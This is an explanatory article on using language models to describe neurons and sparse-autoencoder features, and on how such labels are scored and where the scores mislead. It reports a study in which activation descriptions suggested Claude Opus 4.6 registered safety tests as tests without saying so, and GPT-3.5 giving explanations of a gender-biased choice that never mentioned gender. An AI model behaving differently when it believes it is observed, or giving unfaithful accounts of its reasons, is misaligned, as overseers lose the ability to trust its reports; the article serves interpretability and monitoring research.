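# Using language models to describe what internal representations encode, and how far the descriptions can be trusted

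## What a model's internal representations are, and what it means to describe one in words

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make its prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, which contain whatever information it has extracted from the text. These lists are its internal representations, and people cannot read them. Since 2023, a growing body of research has used other language models to describe them. One model receives evidence about a part of the network under study, called the *target model*, and writes in ordinary English what that part captures.

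The number of neurons in a language model is reason enough to automate the work of describing them. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 OpenAI researchers used the larger GPT-4 to label them, according to Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Developers also want to audit a model before they release it, and the model's own writing doesn't show everything it computes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of the internal state of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 during safety tests. Some of the descriptions indicated that the model represented the situation as a test, even in transcripts where it had not written that it was being tested.

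### From text to activations

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks each token up in a table and replaces it with a fixed list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in a sentence about rivers.

The list then goes through a stack of *layers*; GPT-3 had 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a part known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list that came in. After layer $l$, the list at a given position is therefore a running total,

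$$h_l = e + \sum_{k=1}^{l} o_k ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $o_k$ is everything that layer $k$ added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the *residual stream*. They treat it as a communication channel: a layer does no more than take numbers from it and add numbers to it, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless something cancels it. The list has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes one input, usually at one token position. By the middle of the stack, the activation on "bank" in the canoe sentence has picked up information from "canoe", and it no longer matches the activation on "bank" in the loan sentence.

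We can't expect a single entry in the residual stream, such as entry 417, to stand for something like the degree to which the text is about water, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's output. Suppose we pick any rotation $R$, replace every activation $h$ with $Rh$, replace every matrix $W$ through which a layer takes in the stream with $WR^{-1}$, and apply $R$ to what the layers add. Since $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$, every layer receives the same input as before and the model's output does not change, although the numbers in the stream do. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. What entry 417 holds depends on how training happened to lay out the space. Any meaning lies along directions, which are particular combinations of all the entries, and the list of entries does not show which directions those are.

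### Why single neurons are hard to label

The MLP looks more promising because it computes a longer list and applies a simple function to each entry separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. This step singles out the individual entries, called *neurons*, so it makes sense to ask which inputs turn one on.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count from 2020 in which the neurons examined in one small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

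The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five properties of an input in two dimensions. When all five properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was rare, the network stored additional ones despite some interference, because two rare properties seldom occur together and so are seldom confused. A network that represents many rare properties this way will spread each of them over many neurons, and each neuron will help represent many properties.

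Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which one arises without it. Suppose a network has a single on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A perfectly but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to both A and B, even though it is harder to label.

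### Splitting an activation into features

If meaning lies along directions, and there are more meaningful directions than dimensions, one can try to learn a dictionary of them. This is what a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into a list $z$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually far larger than $d$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

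$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a constant offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, measures how strongly the remainder matches each of $n$ learned patterns, shifts the results by $b_{\text{enc}}$, and sets everything negative to zero (the function ReLU). The decoder adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its entry in $z$. Those columns are the dictionary. Each is a direction in activation space, and the word *feature* will mean such a direction, with $z_i$ as the strength at which feature $i$ is active. Training minimises

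$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises having too much switched on at once. Gao and colleagues themselves preferred a variant that drops the second term and simply keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues learned 16 million from GPT-4. As an invented example, suppose one feature is active only on the word "bank" in river contexts. Its strength is 6 on "They dragged the canoe up the bank" and 0 on "The bank refused the loan."

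An SAE loses some of the information in the activations it reconstructs. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. An SAE's features can also divide up concepts in unexpected ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that a specialised feature may activate in place of a general one. A "rivers" feature could then be inactive on the canoe sentence because the river-bank feature already covers it, and a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model hadn't represented a river.

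The training loss also has no term for readability. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the SAE would score just as well on that loss if nobody could make sense of any of its features. It produces directions and strengths, which someone still has to describe in words.

### What a description can be about

Describing a model's internal representations can mean two different jobs. The first is to describe a *unit*, meaning a single neuron, feature or other learned direction, across many inputs. An *explainer* is a language model that labels the unit after reading examples of text that activate it. For a hypothetical feature, the label might be "the word 'bank' when it means the side of a river". This is a general claim, so anyone can test it on sentences the explainer never saw.

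The second job is to describe one activation on one input. A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes the activation vector and describes it in words; the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contain one. For the last word of the canoe sentence, it might produce "a boating trip, the party has just come ashore, the sentence is about to end". The description has several parts because the activation is a sum of many features. No other input is expected to produce the same activation, so a tester can't check the description against further examples and has to find another test.

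For either job, the description may concern the input, what the representation encodes, or what the representation causes the model to do. In the canoe sentence:

- The input is a sentence about a canoe that ends in the word "bank".
- The activation might encode the riverside sense of "bank", which appears nowhere in the text as such.
- The effect might be to make words like "muddy" more likely in what the model writes next.

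An activation can leave out much of the input and can also hold information that the input lacks, although the two often overlap and are easy to confuse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes statements that an input supports from those that an activation supports. For example, if developers train a secret into a model and it never comes up in the model's conversations, only the activations support statements about it. By that paper's definitions, such statements are the only ones on which a monitor with access to the internals can outperform one that reads only the transcript.

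Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes that researchers can often extract information from an activation without knowing whether the model's later computations use it. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask for one account of when a feature is active and another of what changes downstream when someone alters its strength. The two accounts should agree, and experiments are needed to check whether they do.

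### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction on which most later work relies. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its result. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a convincing but false account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend. They were writing about explanations of a model's decisions, but the idea of faithfulness extends straightforwardly to descriptions of internal representations. A faithful description is true of what the representation encodes or does.

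Two of their arguments are important for explanations written by a language model. First, human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because people who could tell by looking would not need the explanation. Second, usefulness cannot establish it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, but none would reflect the model's reasoning. Language models are very good at writing plausible prose, so reading well is weak evidence that a description is faithful.

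Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out and will fail on some input. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. That seems right, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers still assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

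### Four ways to be wrong

Here are four faulty labels for the river-bank feature. All of them would pass a casual reading.

| Faulty label | Error | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'bank' in reports of floods on the Mississippi" | Confabulation | No example mentions a flood or that river |
| "banks and other financial institutions" | Describer's bias | The explainer fell back on the commonest sense of the word |
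| "the word 'bank'" | Overbreadth | It takes in loans and savings, on which the feature is silent |
| "the phrase 'river bank'" | Omission | It leaves out canals, streams and the canoe |

*Overbreadth* and *omission* are opposite faults, and both can be measured. Suppose "bank" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, 100 of them meaning a riverbank, and the feature is active on exactly those 100. The label "the word 'bank'" covers all 100, but only a tenth of its predictions of activity are correct. If 30 of the 100 are in the phrase "river bank", the label "the phrase 'river bank'" is always correct when it predicts activity but misses the other 70. Feldhus and Kopf use "purity" for the share of such predictions that are correct and "coverage" for the share of active cases that the label includes. A test that mainly measures coverage will pass overbroad labels. Gao and colleagues, for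 example, report a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description that fitted every "stop" still scored well.

An explanation can mislead by omission even when every word of it is accurate. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and still chose the woman 70% of the time when they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. The model was explaining its own answers rather than describing its activations, but descriptions of activations can have the same fault, which a reader can't spot from the text alone.

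*Confabulation*, which many papers call hallucination, is a fluent, specific claim that nothing in the input or the activation supports. It tends to stay close to the input's topic. For example, Fraser-Taliante and colleagues trained a verbalizer that, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Readers can catch that error by checking the passage, but they can't check a made-up claim about what the model was inferring this way.

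Unlike the other three, *bias from the describer* is a cause, and it can lead to any of them. Feldhus and Kopf suggest that explainers may favour simple concepts, such as city names, and miss relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement, but leave the question open. The describer's knowledge can also produce a *correct* description for the wrong reason. A model given a sentence containing "canoe" and "bank" can write "the riverside sense of the word" from its knowledge of English, whatever the feature encodes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges a version of this problem in its own experiments, where the verbalizer starts as a copy of the same base model as the target. The two therefore tend to predict text in similar ways, and the experiments do not show which parts of a description came from the activation and which the verbalizer would have guessed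 without it.

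## Writing a description from the examples that activate a unit

The most common way to label a unit is to collect passages of text on which it is active, show them to an explainer, and ask what they have in common. The explainer guesses from the text and some numbers attached to it, without seeing the unit's weights or the activation vector, so the label depends heavily on which passages the researchers chose.

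### The original pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. For each GPT-2 XL neuron, the OpenAI team's steps were:

1. Run a large collection of texts, called a *corpus*, through the target model and record the neuron's activation at every token. The corpus contained 50,000 texts, according to the course notes of Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*.
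2. Keep the 20 texts on which the neuron was most active. Random texts led to worse explanations.
3. Show these to the explainer, GPT-4, as a list, with one token per line and the activation next to it.
4. Ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

Take the invented river-bank feature again, and suppose its three strongest passages are:

- "They dragged the canoe up the bank" (6 on "bank")
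- "Anglers sat along the bank, watching their floats" (6 on "bank")
- "The ferry drifted towards the far bank" (5 on "bank")

All the other tokens have an activation of 0. An explainer might reasonably return "the word 'bank' in passages about boats and fishing", which fits every passage it was given but is wrong. Finding the error would require different passages.

Most of GPT-4's labels for real neurons were poor. Bills and colleagues scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, with 1 as a perfect score. OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were much lower for larger target models.

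The choice of unit was probably part of the problem. In one experiment, the researchers searched for directions that were easy to explain, instead of using single neurons. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10, the average score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the directions, since the search adjusts each one to fit its own label. A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

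### From neurons to millions of features

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the pipeline to SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received each excerpt as running text, with markers around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed underneath. They instructed it to write a short description and not to list alternatives.

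At this setting, labeling a million features costs about $200. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the new pipeline, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

A better explainer improves labels only up to a point. Paulo and colleagues scored labels partly by asking another model whether highlighted tokens fitted the label. Random labels had a median accuracy of 0.51 on this test. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.70, and those from the 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.76. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from people both scored 0.75, although people labelled only 100 features. If people do no better from the same excerpts, the remaining errors are probably due in large part to the excerpts, or to features that have no short description.

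### Which passages the explainer reads

Labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 excerpts. Median accuracy on the highlighted-token test was 0.73 with the strongest excerpts, 0.76 with excerpts drawn at random from all those that activated the feature, and 0.77 with excerpts drawn equally from each band of activation strength.

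The differences are small on average but can be large for a single feature. When shown only the strongest examples of one Gemma feature, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When shown examples from across the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This wider label had an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the narrow one. The feature seems to respond partly to a shared string of letters, which is hard to guess from the strongest examples because they are about chemical and military buffers.

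Wider sampling can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a label about food and leftovers, which had an accuracy of 0.89. Examples from the whole range produced a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57, barely better than a random label. Sampling across the range looks like the better default, but since scoring now takes little compute, it makes sense to write a label each way and keep the one that predicts better. The test passages also need to cover the whole range, because a label written from the strongest examples will look best when tested on similarly strong examples.

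A unit's label can change completely depending on the corpus its examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as an air battle over London. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, characters took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set alone would have supported a confident label. The neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora.

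Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from one cluster. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space and so supplies a different cluster. They annotated only a few dozen lists of each kind, but the result seriously weakens the case for treating similar top examples as proof that a unit has a meaning.

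Paulo and colleagues found much less dependence on the corpus. Median scores barely changed when they switched from web text to the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data. But both corpora are broad mixtures, so this is a far milder test than going from Quora to novels. The switch had more effect on which features they could label. In the Gemma SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated on the web sample, compared with 1% on the Pile.

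Short excerpts can leave out the cause of an activation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a labelling method called *np_max-act* that gives the explainer only 24 tokens around the strongest activation and requires a concise answer. If a feature responds to something 200 tokens earlier, such as a change of speaker, the excerpt won't include it. Paulo and colleagues saw little change in median scores when they varied the excerpt length slightly, but they expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on longer contexts. A few such failures would hardly change a median over hundreds of features.

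### Labels that are too general

Even with good excerpts, explainers tend to give a broad, familiar category. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains its explainer with feedback from activations, provides two examples. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to match that label did not activate it at all. *SAEExplainer* narrowed the label to the programming language Dart and named particular code objects, and texts written to match the new label activated the feature strongly. Another feature had the label "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

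The second error complicates Feldhus and Kopf's suspicion that explainers favour simple topics over grammar, because here the explainer chose grammar when the unit actually responded to a single word in a narrow setting. In both cases, the explanation was too general.

Mixed examples make this worse. Neuronpedia shows an explainer's working notes on a unit whose most strongly activating tokens included "of", "to", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak". The explainer wrote that the unit might identify "specific linguistic structures or specific naming conventions", a description that would cover a large share of all English text.

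A description can also name an abstract concept when the unit is responding to words that usually accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, consider features that researchers select because they are more active on text containing reasoning. Their simplified mathematical analysis indicates that an SAE can keep a stable surface cue that accompanies reasoning and lose much of the variation in the reasoning itself. They propose testing for this directly by inserting such cues into other text and seeing whether the feature activates anyway.

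### Looking for counterexamples

The label for the river-bank feature was "the word 'bank' in passages about boats and fishing". To test it, one can look for sentences where the label and the feature disagree:

| Sentence | What the label predicts for "bank" | Actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| "The trawler's owner asked the bank for a loan" | Active | 0 |
| "Cyclists rested on the canal bank" | Inactive | 6 |

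The first sentence shows that a boating context isn't enough to activate the unit, and the second shows that it isn't needed. The explainer can revise the label to "the word 'bank' when it means the ground beside water". In a version of this method, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation. OpenAI reports that this raised the scores.

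Randomly chosen sentences would rarely expose a label that is too broad. As Paulo and colleagues point out, most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word. A feature for the riverside sense of "bank" and the label "the word 'bank'" would therefore agree on nearly every random passage. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for *close negatives*, sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. Testing with close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

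Ma and colleagues also build each label from separate components, so that it can describe a feature with more than one meaning, and refine the labels over several rounds using a tree-based procedure. They found that both changes improved the explanations.

### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

When a neuron responds to unrelated things, a single label will be either vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o for an inclusive first description and then split it into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol '#'". They group similar conditions and choose one representative from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each representative up to five times. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new candidates, and the system keeps the best.

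Liu and colleagues found an average of about 2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in three open models. They had picked the neurons in each layer that were most often active, so these averages may not hold for neurons in general. The rewriting step raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The full system and the version without rewriting split the neurons identically, so the gain is evidence for revising labels against activations but doesn't show how much the splitting helps.

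One of their own examples gives some reason for caution. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of the Llama model, the first description covered words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", the starts of code comments, and faulty code. The system split this into 16 conditions and ended with six labels. Three of the labels concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment, so they may not be separate meanings. The calculation words are gone. The final text also describes empty or oddly placed double curly braces. Excerpts elsewhere in the paper use double curly braces to highlight active tokens, so the explainer may well have described the highlighting. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer in their prompt not to mention its markers, presumably for this reason.

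### Labels from a unit's effect on the output

All the methods so far describe what activates a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help the model write a capital letter or count sentences, and the activating text would look the same either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and that the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

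Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the explainer evidence about outputs in two ways. The first, VocabProj, takes the unit's direction $v_f$ and passes it through the model's last step, which normally turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

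Here LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, raises the unit to a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. TokenChange takes a little more compute than VocabProj, which needs a single matrix multiplication, but it measures the effect of intervening on the unit.

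Input and output evidence together can reveal a meaning that neither shows alone. One feature activates mainly on passages about competition in business and finance, and turning it up makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features, 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In half of the remaining pairs, the labels described complementary aspects of the feature, and in the other half, the output label was a more general version of the input label.

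Labels from activating examples were usually better at predicting which inputs would activate a unit, while labels from VocabProj better described the unit's effect on output. In the output test, a judge model used a label to pick which of three sets of texts came from turning up the feature. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, it succeeded for about 49% of labels from activating examples and 56% of labels from VocabProj, compared with 33% by chance. For Gemma, giving the explainer both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% on both the input and output tests. This is one of the better-supported improvements to the basic pipeline, and Neuronpedia has adopted a simple form of it in *np_acts-logits-general*, which adds the feature's top ten output tokens to the excerpt.

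Output evidence also helps with "dead" features, which never activate on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output labels and tokens of 1,850 such features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. In nearly three quarters of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. These results show that the features can activate, but give little evidence of what they do in normal writing.

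VocabProj works less well in early layers, and neither method suits features that are hard to express as words, such as a token's position in the text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead explains SAE features by putting their representations into words.

### Trained explainers and agents

An explainer can also be trained to write descriptions. Transluce, an interpretability research organisation, fine-tuned a model to describe neurons, generated several labels for each one, and kept the label that best predicted the activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these labels on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by checking whether sentences written to fit a label activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did. Transluce's labels passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for labels from an ordinary prompted explainer. This 4-point gain reflects the whole procedure, so choosing among several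 labels may have contributed as much as the training. The Dart and "Hates" examples from *SAEExplainer* are encouraging, but its developers chose them to show the method at its best.

Another approach is to let the explainer run its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system that does this for image models. It gives the language model GPT-4V tools to retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, and edit existing ones. GPT-4V looks at the results before deciding what to try next. For instance, if a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, MAIA can remove the grass and check whether the neuron still responds. MAIA was compared with MILAN, an older method that writes a description in one step, on artificial neurons with known correct labels. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to descriptions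 written by people.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to SAE features in language models. Its agent writes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to tell them apart, and revises them based on the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop for Gemma 2 2B. The loop tests each hypothesis on the SAE's real activations, writes a criticism, proposes a new hypothesis, and ranks all the hypotheses on seven measures.

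An agent's advantage is that it can write a sentence the corpus lacks, such as one about cyclists on a canal bank, but it still has to generate that sentence. In the Gemma system, the tool that explains features uses the same language model as the agent by default, so a meaning that model never proposes may go untested.

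## Scoring a description of a unit, and what a high score shows

A label is a claim about which texts activate a unit, so researchers can test it by using it to predict activations. They give the label and some test passages to another language model, the *scorer*, and ask it to predict where the unit is active. The scorer can't see the recorded activations, and the label gets a higher score the closer the predictions are to those activations. Researchers use these scores to choose between labels, and average them to compare explainers and SAEs.

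### Three ways to score a label

In *simulation*, the method OpenAI used for its neuron labels, the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_i$, over all tokens of all test passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

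The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score near 0 means the two are unrelated.

Suppose a feature's true activations on a six-token passage are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 1, and a scorer given the label predicts 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0. Both lists average about 1.67. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 55.3, and the squared deviations sum to 65.3 and 51.3, so $r = 55.3/\sqrt{65.3 \times 51.3} \approx 0.96$. The scorer was wrong about the last two tokens, but the correlation is high because it depends mostly on the one large activation, which the scorer predicted closely.

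Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. An SAE feature is at zero on almost all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. They introduced two cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers:

- In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the feature.
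- *Fuzzing* is the highlighted-token test from the previous section, in which the scorer decides whether marked tokens fit the label. In positive items the marks are on tokens that activated the feature, and in negative items they are on other tokens.

A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on positive and negative items:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{positive}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{negative}]\big)$$

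With 20 positive items and 5 negative ones, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the level of chance. Some papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scorer is more confident in a "yes" for a random positive item than for a random negative one, which is also 0.5 at chance.

Detection and fuzzing can score the same label differently. Suppose a feature is active on the word "to", but only in recipes, and its label is "the word 'to'". Nearly every passage contains "to", so the label is useless for detection. It can still score well on fuzzing, because it distinguishes marks on "to" from marks on other words.

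Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the text. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The higher correlation was a reason to prefer fuzzing, but later work has found serious problems with it as a scoring method.

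### Rules that never read the label

In the earlier six-token passage, a rule that always predicts 1 on the third token and 0 everywhere else gets $r \approx 0.99$, which is better than the scorer that read the label. That is luck in a single passage, but such a rule would do well on the whole test if the people who built it cut every passage so that the strongest activation falls in the same place.

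Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that public test sets do have regularities like this. Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests on features from GPT-2 small. Its passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen compared language-model scorers with rules that look only at how a test item was built:

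| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 small features (balanced accuracy) | "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same test | "Yes" if the number of marks differs from the usual number in negative items | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 Gemma 2 2B features (balanced accuracy) | The same rule about the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
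| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons (correlation) | Active throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. GPT-4, which did the scoring there, was never shown that order, so it could not have used it.

The centre-token result depends on a guess about which tokens had marks. Neuronpedia did not store this information, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version was in use. If the marks in the negative items are instead placed at random, the centre-token rule scores 0.880 and no longer beats the scorers on clearly more than half of the runs. The rule about the number of marks doesn't depend on this guess. In the GPT-2 data, negative items had 3.6 marks on average and positive items had 1.9.

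The scorers did not necessarily exploit the regularity in the test. The centre-token rule gives the wrong answer on a few items, and Chen checked how three scorers handled them on a subset of 50 features. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 positive items with no mark in the centre and rejected all 5 negative items that had one. This gives no sign that they followed the rule, but 16 items are too few to settle it. It is also unclear whether they used the number of marks. The comparison does show that a balanced accuracy of 0.838 on these items is not, on its own, evidence that the label is any good.

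Chen built a cleaner test of whether a scorer can succeed by using the label. The test uses 64-token windows of web text, cut so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere in the window. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, Jev's simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled them so that Jev received the wrong ones. The best rule that always picks the same position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Some scorers therefore do use the label, and shuffling the labels is an easy way to check.

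The easier test seems mainly to have inflated the scores. Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages and 0.331 on the natural windows, although the two sets also differ in length and in their mix of passages. Feature rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.73, and Chen's test did not show that the regularity had reordered them. With one scorer and 49 features, the test could easily have missed a partial reordering.

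Models trained on such data are at greater risk. A small model that Chen trained to predict activations on the stored passages scored 0.526 on new features, and 0.438 when trained without any labels.

Chen also derives a limit on how well any rule can do if it sees only the marks:

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the pattern of marks differs between positive and negative items. It is 0 if each pattern is equally likely in both groups and 1 if the groups share no patterns. Copying the marks of randomly chosen positive items onto the negative ones would bring TV to 0, so no rule based only on the marks could beat chance. Chen has not yet built a test this way. The current version of Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source labelling and scoring library, always marks the same position in negative items, and a rule using that position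 scores 0.978.

### What a few test passages can miss

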